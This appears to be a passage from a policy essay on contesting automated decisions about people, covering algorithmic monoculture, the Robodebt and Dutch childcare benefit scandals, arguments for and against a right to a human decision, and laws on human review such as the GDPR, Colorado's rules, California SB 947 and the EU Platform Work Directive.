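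Peng and Garg had already made the point about numbers in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). They also showed that a shared algorithm can help the successful applicants, who tend to get several offers and can pick their favourite. Kim and colleagues found the same in their simulations. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

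These are good reasons to doubt that monoculture raises unemployment, but weaker reasons to doubt that a person often can't go elsewhere. Suppose a shared algorithm wrongly ranks Carla among the bottom ten. Somebody else gets the job she would have had, so unemployment doesn't change, but every employer Carla could turn to has made the same mistake about her.

The objection also holds only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone above a set score, separate algorithms will let more people in, but reply that this just assumes there are more jobs. Their reply is fair for jobs but weaker for loans, since a lender with enough capital can lend to everyone who passes. It hardly applies to platform accounts, because wrongly banning one seller from a marketplace doesn't free up a place for another. Monoculture is therefore probably a bigger problem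 for borrowers and platform users than for job applicants, although most of the evidence about people comes from hiring.

### Errors and who pays for them

People may have no alternative to a public agency, because nobody can switch to a different tax office. Two scandals show how much harm such an agency's errors can do.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It covered payments as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this method effectively assumed people earned a steady income all year, which is often false for students and people without standard full-time jobs.

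Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads it over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income. The system then wrongly calculates that she was overpaid. To prove she owes nothing, she needs records of her earnings in each fortnight, perhaps from years ago.

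*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. Some people challenged their debts and won, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions against income averaging. It also notes that other people couldn't respond to the letters because of disability or distress.

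The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but that the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

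The government did eventually pay for its errors, but too late to do much to make the people running a scheme more careful. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it had claimed. A court approved the latest settlement only in June 2026, more than six years after the government gave up averaging, and taxpayers are paying for it.

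The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved both software and a harsh rule. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. For years it reclaimed the full amount, even for a small fault. A parent who received €15,000 but couldn't document €500 of her own contribution might have to repay all €15,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them affordable repayment plans.

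From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why a file had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. In 2021, it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

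Software wasn't the main cause of this disaster. Officials made the final decisions, human investigators singled out many of the families without the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. This supports Langford's objection to critics of automated government in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020), which is that human officials can be biased, lazy or mistaken too, and that their reasoning is also a "black box". He thinks we should try to minimise the danger whether it comes from people or machines.

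He is right, but the argument doesn't assume that software makes more mistakes than people. Someone harmed as badly by a clerk's mistake has just as good a claim to challenge it, and courts and tribunals were hearing such claims long before anyone automated the decisions. Automation matters because it repeats a mistake. A clerk who misunderstood averaging could have harmed the people whose files she handled, while the same misunderstanding in Robodebt affected 433,000 people. Repetition should also make a mistake easier to notice, and one correction can fix every case, but in Australia that took about four years.

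### What makes power over users legitimate

Many people who accept all this about governments would say that private companies owe their customers much less. A state can tax and imprison people who never agreed to join it, while a café can turn away a customer without holding a hearing. Companies also have rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech.

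Stewart offers three reasons for putting duties on companies anyway: some laws already do so, such as the American credit reporting law that lets people dispute errors; people rely on these companies and have few alternatives; and companies benefit from discovering their own errors. The first reason shows that such duties are workable, not that they are justified. The third may even weaken the case for them, since companies that benefit from finding their errors may act without being forced to. The second is the strongest, but it doesn't explain why having power over someone creates a duty to answer to them.

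In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being free means more than being left alone. A slave whose master is kind may do as he likes all day, but he is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, without having to respect their interests. By this definition, a ride-app company that is free to close drivers' accounts whenever it likes dominates its drivers, even if it never closes one.

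On this view, better software wouldn't solve the problem. If a platform's fraud detector never made a mistake, the third premise would be false, but the platform could still change its rules at any time, and drivers would still have to please it. A right to challenge its decisions would limit that power, and so would a good exit. Pettit has written that workers are less at an employer's mercy if they can easily find another job. This also answers the worry that his account makes every café owner a tyrant, because a café has little power over customers who can easily go to another one.

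The philosopher Seth Lazar focuses on how platforms govern relations between their users. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025) and related essays, he argues that a company exercises a kind of governing power when it decides who can reach whom and what they see of each other. He argues that the company must therefore justify what it uses this power for, how it uses it, and why it should be the one to hold it.

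Lazar's argument demands more of a platform that people can easily leave than Pettit's account does. Suppose a social network gives every suspended user a fair and quick appeal. It can justify how it uses its power, at least towards those users, but a private company still writes the rules for a large part of public debate. Leaving doesn't solve this problem either, because the network still shapes what a former user's neighbours and politicians read. If Lazar is right, people are owed some say over the rules as well as a remedy for individual decisions.

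The five-step argument requires only the claim that someone who can do a person serious harm, and whom that person can't realistically avoid, should have to answer to them for it. One can believe that and still think that a café or a small online forum may exclude anyone, within the limits of discrimination law.

### From answerability to a remedy

Even if power should be answerable, each person may not need a remedy, because a company could answer to a regulator instead. A later section covers whether that would work better. But a regulator that improves a system next year doesn't restore an account that someone needs this week, which is at least some reason to give individuals a remedy too.

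Remedies also cost money, and guilty people will use them. Investigating all 147,000 flagged accounts in the earlier example would take about 24,500 hours, and honest users would probably pay for much of that through higher fees. It would be hard to justify spending as much effort on a deleted comment as on a closed account that provides someone's whole income. How much a company owes a person should depend on what she stands to lose and how easily she can go elsewhere.

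Making it easier for people to go elsewhere may sometimes cost less than reviewing decisions. A rule that let drivers take their ratings to a competing app would make a suspension less damaging without anyone reviewing it. As a remedy for monoculture, Creel favours having each firm add some randomness to its decisions. If the ten lenders that share a model each approved a random 10% of the applicants the model refused, a refused applicant would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one offer, and the share of applicants refused by all ten would fall from 20% to about 7%. The lenders would also make some bad loans, so they are unlikely to do this voluntarily.

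None of this would have helped the people affected by Robodebt, who had no other welfare agency to turn to. They needed an effective way to challenge their debts, but a win at the tribunal applied only to the debts of the person who brought the case.

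## Whether there is a right to a decision by a human being

If a second program had detected Robodebt's averaging error within a day, most people affected would presumably have preferred that to a tribunal hearing months later. Many people still believe that someone subject to a serious decision is entitled to have a human being make it, or at least reconsider it, even if a better program is available.

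According to *The right to human decision* (2026), governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed, on paper, some version of a right to a decision by a human being, including the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States.

### Three versions of the right

The paper distinguishes three versions of a right to a human decision. In the weakest, software may decide, but the person can contest the decision before a human reviewer. A stronger version lets her choose a human decider from the start. The strongest bars machines from making certain kinds of decisions, even if the person would prefer a machine.

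Under the mildest version of the right, an employee would review the software's refusal of Anna's loan application. Under the stronger version, she could have asked for a loan officer to handle her application from the start. Under a ban, the lender couldn't have let software decide, even if Anna had wanted an answer in ten seconds.

A right to contest a decision can be justified as a way of catching mistakes. A right to choose a human from the start requires some reason why Anna's preference should count even if the software would have treated her correctly. Perhaps that is why *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lets "competing legitimate grounds" override the choice of a human contact. A ban on automated decisions requires a reason to overrule people who would prefer them. Article 22 of the GDPR combines all three. It is worded like a right to opt out, but the Court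 of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle, and people whose cases fall under the contract or consent exception get a right to contest instead.

People take part in every automated decision by choosing the data, the target and the threshold. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), therefore argues that a right to a human decision makes sense only as a demand about timing. A human being has to exercise judgement about the particular person, not just about the system that will assess her.

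### Dignity and being heard

The argument from dignity starts from the premise that every person has a worth that others must respect. On this view, respecting someone means considering her as a particular person when deciding something important about her, and only another person can do that. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) concludes from this that humans should keep the final say, or at least a power of review, in fields such as credit, employment and criminal justice.

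Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the last one is doubtful. Huq points out that a human decision can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to explain her failings to a hurried official who takes a dislike to her, and a machine could spare her that. He also thinks "dignity" means too many things to settle the matter, and quotes the philosopher Schopenhauer, who called it "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Huq is right about the welfare office, but some claimants would still rather talk to a person, so his example is a better argument against forcing a human decider on everyone than against offering one.

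People also want to be heard and to know why a decision went against them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites older experiments in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to change the outcome. If being heard matters for its own sake, an accurate decision can still wrong someone who had no hearing.

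*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the duty to explain a decision also restrains human decision-makers, who worry about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and what will happen if someone reviews their work. Software can produce an explanation for the person affected, but it has no reputation to protect, so the explanation can inform that person without restraining the software in the same way.

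### Moral judgement

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), reply to what they call the "awful human argument", the claim that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They accept that people can be biased, slow and inconsistent, but they object that many decisions about people have no correct answer, so a machine cannot get them right more often.

There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but how long his sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, which people disagree about. A program might predict whether he will offend again, but it can't settle how much that prediction should count. Solove and Matsumi think that emotion helps people weigh such things, and that machines neither feel nor understand it. They also worry that a decision-maker who has one precise number will give too little weight to everything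 that isn't quantified.

Their point about correct answers is strong, but it is weaker as an argument for human deciders in general, because some decisions depend on factual questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Many value judgements also don't have to be made case by case. Legislators could decide how much the risk of reoffending should count and have software apply that weight to everyone, which would still leave the moral choice with people.

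Solove and Matsumi would probably answer that no set of weights can account for every case, and that some inconsistency is healthy. They note that a biased rule applied consistently can do more harm than the scattered prejudices of individual people, much as a shared hiring model can exclude the same person from every employer that uses it.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the fact that every rule fits some people badly. Nobody knows in advance which people these are, because a decider who knew would fix the rule. High accuracy doesn't help much because it is an average across people. A decider who could seriously harm someone therefore needs good grounds for thinking that the rule fits that person, and should not just presume it.

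How good the grounds for a decision must be depends on three factors. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, either because nobody collected the information or because the future is not yet settled. Harm is how badly the decision could affect her. The greater the potential harm, the more individualisation and certainty the decider needs.

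More individualisation doesn't always mean more certainty. A medical program that compares patients by current weight may find thousands of similar cases, but if it compares them by their weight in every year of their lives, it may find almost none. Some uncertainty can't be removed. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because she might one day commit murder. Even with a rule that used every fact available at birth, the prediction would be too uncertain to justify confining her.

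They don't give a formula, but a simple one shows how harm and uncertainty interact. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest user does harm $H$, and leaving a fraudster alone does harm $S$. If the chance that the user is a fraudster is $p$, a ban does less expected harm than inaction only when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+S}$$

If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster do equal harm, the platform needs to be more than 50% sure that an account is fraudulent before banning it. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad, the platform needs to be more than 90% sure. The flagged accounts in the earlier example had only a 32% chance of being fraudulent, so banning them all would make sense only if a missed fraudster did more than twice as much harm as a wrongful ban.

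A decision can violate the right without being mistaken. If a judge sentenced people by flipping a coin, some of them would get the sentence they deserved, but all of them could complain. And a careful decision-maker can make a mistake without violating the right. This distinction is useful when nobody can prove a mistake, as when a judge refuses bail to a defendant who says he would have turned up for trial.

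This is a right to careful treatment more than a right to a human decision. One of Cen and Raghavan's examples, mandatory death sentences, is a rule that people applied. The US Supreme Court ruled against such sentences in 1976 because the sentencer had to consider the individual offender's character and record. A program that recognised an unusual case and declined to decide it could respect the right better than a clerk working through a checklist. The best reason to want a human decision is that people can consider a fact nobody planned for, such as a defendant's dependants, while most of the systems Cen and Raghavan had in mind accept only a fixed set of inputs.

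### Huq's case against the right

Huq tests four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. He writes about governments that grant benefits or use coercion, not about private companies.

Huq disputes the justification that humans are more accurate, arguing that machines generally make fewer errors when they make large numbers of predictions from good data. Machines may make more errors about one racial group than another, but so do people, and returning to a less accurate human process wouldn't fix that disparity.

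Another justification is the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq doubts that taking part has much value in itself. An untrained defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and if she wants an explanation of a complicated model, she may get a better one from another program than from an official. If she is really hoping for mercy, nobody is entitled to that. He suspects that any remaining preference for a human decision is close to an aesthetic one, and that her children may not share it.

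Giving reasons can also change the result, and Huq discusses an example that is hard for his view. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. She was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right designed for her would be open to everyone. Undeserving applicants, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", would appeal too, and reviewers couldn't reliably tell who was honest. The better-off would probably appeal more often. If an undeserving applicant wins, someone who needs the housing may lose it.

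Huq's main evidence that human discretion can make a system worse comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies also found larger racial disparities. He also cites research finding that probation officers made risk scores less accurate when they overrode them. The next section examines such evidence.

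Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Software refuses 1,000 claims, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer reconsiders all of them and reverses 60% of the wrong refusals, but also 10% of the right ones. She corrects 60 errors and makes 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130. If only 10 of the refusals had been wrong, she would have corrected 6 and made 99 new ones. In general, if a share $e$ of the refusals is wrong, and the reviewer reverses a share $c$ of the wrong ones and $n$ of the right ones, she reduces the number of errors only if

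$$c\,e > n\,(1-e)$$

But the same reviewer would do a lot of good on the platform that flagged 147,000 accounts, because about two-thirds of those flags were wrong. She would reinstate 59,700 honest users and 4,750 fraudsters, cutting the errors among those accounts by more than half. Huq's argument therefore depends on how often the contested decisions are wrong, not on how accurate the system is overall.

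Other justifications concern the decision itself, which some people think must be based on reasons and must treat the person as an individual. Huq observes that governments do many things without giving reasons, such as declining to hear an appeal. He adds that a program's designers have reasons for building it as they do, though they settle on those reasons long before the program is applied to anyone's case.

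Huq takes the point about individuals more seriously, and explains it with the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue now, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. A court that punishes people because of statistics about others like them is in the owner's position, and behaving well doesn't protect anyone from punishment. This is a good reason not to establish guilt by statistics, but he thinks it has little bearing on most government uses of machine learning, which predict what people will do.

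The last justification is that human deciders benefit society at large. They slow the state down, which could matter greatly with armed drones, and they might offset people's excessive faith in machines or the growing power of those who own the machines. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that scattered individuals using a personal right could do much about them. He would rather rely on audits or on breaking up concentrations of power.

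### A well-calibrated machine instead

Huq would keep machines away from decisions where the data are inadequate, where nobody can measure what matters, or where someone must make an ethical judgement. This amounts to a ban on machines making some decisions, although he derives it from what machines can't do and not from a right to a human decision.

Elsewhere Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Under his broader definition, the system must, at a minimum, not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual standards of performance. It must also satisfy due process, privacy and equality requirements, though he leaves much of the detail to other work.

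Such a right would probably have helped the people Robodebt affected more than a right to a human decision, because the method itself was at fault, and one successful challenge could have ended its use for everyone. It would help Catherine Taylor much less. Huq says to ask whether a flawed system assessed her, since an error alone doesn't show that anyone wronged her. If the system was good, she apparently has no complaint, even though she still has no housing.

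His evidence also doesn't fit Taylor's case very well. Probation officers who overrode risk scores were trying to predict behaviour, which people do badly. Someone reviewing Taylor's refusal had to find out whether the information about her was true, and a person who is worse than a model at predicting crime can still be good at noticing a wrong record.

### A right to automation

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than Huq. She proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms people. She also thinks the law should sometimes forbid humans to intervene. She thinks critics of AI list its failures without asking how well the people it would replace perform. She wants lawmakers to compare people and AI on their results, how many people they can serve, how well anyone can explain their decisions or trace their failures, how likely they are to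 improve, and who is liable for harm.

She gives the example that aircraft must use autopilot when they fly only 1,000 feet above one another. This shows that regulators will take control away from humans when that makes people safer. But people don't agree on what a just criminal sentence is, as they do on what a safe flight is.

Lobel's example of clearing criminal records is more helpful. Several laws let people with old convictions clear their records, but many of those eligible never complete the paperwork, so she supports having the state find and clear the records automatically. These people would probably gain nothing from a human decision, because the automated system gives them what the law already promises. An agency could therefore automate approvals and require a person to review every refusal, which would give both Lobel and her opponents much of what they want.

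### What people find fair

Whether people prefer a human depends heavily on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment that Lee published in 2018. Participants thought humans and algorithms were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, partly because being assessed by a machine seemed dehumanising.

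Few studies have separated a dislike of machines from a fear of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried to do so with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which protections it offered. The table gives the average effect of each change on the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

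| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | +27.2 |
| A human reconsiders rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | +6.8 |

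Applicants did not value an appeal more when the system made more errors, although they should have if they wanted it only to correct those errors. They also liked a system in which AI screens applicants before a human decides almost as much as one in which AI only advises, even though no human sees the people the AI screens out. Both results suggest that people value a human presence partly for its own sake.

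Wang and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, applicants gave up nothing to get the protections, and even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, so the experiment can't show how much anyone would want a human if the machine rarely made mistakes.

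In lending, human involvement seems to matter less. Two earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it, and that adding a human supervisor to a hypothetical loan decision didn't make it seem fairer.

A preference for humans can also lead to worse results. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate and they lose money by ignoring it. Huq recounts that in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up software that was very good at locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer. People's sense of what is fair is a reason to offer them a human where little would be lost by it, but it can't show that a worse decision is fairer.

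### Four hard cases

If officials wrongly refused 6% of eligible benefit claimants and a machine wrongly refused 2%, banning the machine would lead to 400 more wrongful refusals for every 10,000 eligible claimants. Only a very strong argument from dignity could justify that. Letting claimants choose an official is easier to defend, since someone who knowingly accepts three times the risk of a wrongful refusal mostly harms herself. But dishonest claimants would also choose officials if officials were easier to fool. A right to contest the machine's refusals avoids both problems, provided the reviewers don't make too many new mistakes.

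Sentencing is the best case for a ban on automated decisions. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a secret commercial risk score. He argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, but held that such a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the score's general accuracy, when the question was whether the score suited Loomis.

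Huq's evidence that judges give similar offenders very different sentences is a problem for a right to a human judge, because such differences are unfair on almost any theory of punishment. Software could help by showing a judge how others have sentenced similar cases. The judge would still have to decide the sentence and answer for it, as supporters of *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) would presumably insist. Even Huq would not let machines make ethical judgements, and sentencing requires many of them.

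A refused loan is different, since the lender mainly wants to predict repayment. If the applicant's record contains somebody else's debt, software might be able to correct it quickly. She has more reason to want a person to review the decision if she missed payments during a long hospital stay and the form has no place to explain that. This supports a right to contest the decision, but hardly a ban on automated lending.

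The last case is a human reviewer who pastes the file into a chatbot and sends back its answer. *The right to human decision* warns that mixed deciders like this will blur the line between human and machine. The reviewer may catch more errors this way than she would alone, so people who want a human only for accuracy have little to object to, but those who want to be heard by a person have been cheated. It would be different if the reviewer read the file, used the chatbot to check her reasoning and could defend the result without it, but the person affected can't tell which happened.

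Putting a human in an automated decision process doesn't ensure that she controls it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo et al., 2026) shows that these set-ups can fail in ways the human can't prevent. She may then take the blame for a decision she had little power over.

### As machines improve

Some of these arguments will weaken as machines improve, and others won't:

| Argument for a human | If machines make fewer errors than people | If they also give better reasons |
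|---|---|---|
| Humans correct mistakes | Weaker, and may come to favour machines | Weaker still, since mistakes are easier to spot |
| A rule may not fit this person | Weaker if the machine can tell when it is unsure | Weaker if it can respond to unexpected facts |
| People should be heard and given reasons | Unchanged | Partly met, but nobody has listened |
| Some decisions need moral judgement | Unchanged | Weaker, though people must still choose the values |
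| Only a person can show respect | Unchanged | Probably unchanged |

The change in the last column is already under way. Much of the writing on both sides describes software that turns a fixed list of facts into a score. But a large language model can read a letter about a hospital stay that no designer anticipated, answer objections and explain its conclusion in plain words. Its explanation may not describe how it reached the result, but that is often true of people too. Cen and Raghavan's best reason for preferring humans is therefore becoming weaker, and so is the claim that machines can't consider anything they can't quantify.

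The arguments that don't depend on accuracy are harder to test and apply to fewer decisions. Even if a machine could predict perfectly who would reoffend, someone would still have to decide how many years in prison that prediction justified, and an offender could reasonably want to hear the sentence from a person. If a perfect machine refused someone a loan and gave a full and accurate explanation, the borrower would have much less to gain from seeing a loan officer.

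## Human review and whether it corrects errors

Software still makes many mistakes about people, and the most practical reason to have a person review its decisions is to correct those mistakes. A review can do that, but it can also leave the mistakes in place or add new ones. The result depends on when the review happens, what the reviewer can see and do, and how often the software was wrong.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

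An employee can check a flagged account before the platform suspends it, or review the suspension afterwards if the user asks. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls a person's part in making the decision "human involvement" and a later review on request "human intervention". The rules on automated decisions don't apply if the human involvement is meaningful. Where they do apply, they provide human intervention as a remedy.

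Early review can prevent harm. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But an early reviewer usually has only the information the company already holds. Someone who asks for a review after the decision can add to that information, for example by sending proof that a temporary driving licence is genuine.

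Many companies also spot-check their systems. Under the ICO's draft, spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the person affected doesn't initiate them. They may reveal a faulty system, but they don't help an honest user whose file nobody picks.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the authority to change the outcome. If she can only send a recommendation to a manager who always sides with the software, her review won't correct any errors.

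A human reviewer also needs time to examine each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but even a well-qualified doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer who sees only a score of 87 out of 100 cannot tell whether it is wrong. She needs the facts behind the score and, ideally, something the software didn't have, such as the original document or the person's own account. The Dutch officials who examined high-scoring childcare benefit files didn't know what had produced the scores, so they could hardly check the basis for them.

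Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software without being penalized for it. If a company blames reviewers for every fraudster they reinstate but never finds out about the honest users they leave suspended, the safe choice is to agree with the software. Extra work can also discourage disagreement. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked image annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A form that requires a written reason for overriding the software, but not for agreeing with it, may therefore discourage overrides even if nobody intended it to.

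### What the laws require of the reviewer

Lawmakers have dealt with these conditions very unevenly:

| Law | When a person reviews | Requirements for the reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Afterwards, on request | None in the article; guidelines call for authority to change the decision and an assessment of all relevant data | One month, extendable |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Afterwards, on request | None in the article; draft guidance calls for authority, training and access to the data | One month, extendable |
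| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Draft rules call for authority, training and, where feasible, independence | 45 days in the August draft |
| California, SB 947 | Before discipline or dismissal | Must corroborate the software's output | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Before suspension or closure, and afterwards on request | Competence, training, authority and protection from punishment | Two weeks to reply |
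| State laws on health insurance | Before a denial of care | Usually a medical licence | Varies |

The British article took full effect on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* leaves the reviewer's qualifications to guidance, although a minister can add requirements by regulation. The ICO's draft guidance also advises companies to record how the reviewer reached a conclusion, and to treat frequent reversals as a sign that the system may be faulty.

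The Act sets looser rules for the police, who can withhold the usual notice, the review on request and the chance to contest for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The police might therefore review a decision about a suspect who doesn't know it was made and has no chance to correct the file.

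Colorado's attorney general has to write rules explaining the right to human review before that right takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft calls for a reviewer who can do the job without the automated tool and, where feasible, isn't the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, reports that a company would have 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to complete the review. The company would still have these duties if a person were involved from the start. In one example in the draft (Colorado Attorney General, 2026), software doesn't recommend a developer for promotion and two people review that result, but the employer must still tell her about the software's role and her right to ask for a further review.

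Businesses object to the timetable. In its October comments, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and the duty to comply (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber has a point that this wouldn't bind anyone later. But a long delay would leave people refused a job or a flat in early 2027 without a review. On the other side, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asks for records made at the time that show what the reviewer considered. Without them, it would be very hard to tell whether the reviewer examined the case carefully or just clicked to approve the decision.

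California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025. The law takes effect in July 2027, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). It forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer therefore has a veto, which most of these laws don't provide.

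According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may corroborate the software's output with personnel files, witness interviews and the like, but also with the data that went into it. This last option weakens the review. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for arriving late twelve times because a faulty clock recorded the wrong times, a reviewer who looks at the clock records will find twelve late arrivals and could report that she has corroborated the output. Asking the supervisor would probably reveal the mistake, but the law doesn't require her to do that. It also gives the worker no right to a second review, only a notice, a contact person and, on request, a description of the data about him. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, so the worker can complain but can't sue under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation,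 although the commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for punitive damages. In such a case, once there is proof that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to show that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the software.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is the strongest of these laws on paper. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Workers can ask for a review of the decision and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

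But a directive generally binds private companies only after a country writes it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and some already had parts of the rules in place. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments intend to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers therefore can't yet rely on the directive's full protection.

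The American laws on health insurance rely on the reviewer's expertise. Besides the Texas and Washington laws mentioned earlier, a California law in force since January 2025 lets only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue deny care as medically unnecessary. A specialist may well notice that a guideline doesn't suit a particular patient. But Cigna's reviewers were doctors too, so a licence doesn't help much unless the doctor has time to read the file.

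### How people behave with a machine's answer in front of them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of a human check makes officials more willing to adopt flawed software. He proposed that an agency should have to show that the oversight works before using the system.

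One cause of the problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have grounds to doubt it. The EU's AI Act names this bias in its rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that these rules only require the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. They argue that it also comes from how the organisation using the system arranges the work, which the supplier doesn't control. The Act does require these organisations to appoint overseers with suitable training and authority, but overseers who know about the bias and are allowed to disagree with the system may still defer to it.

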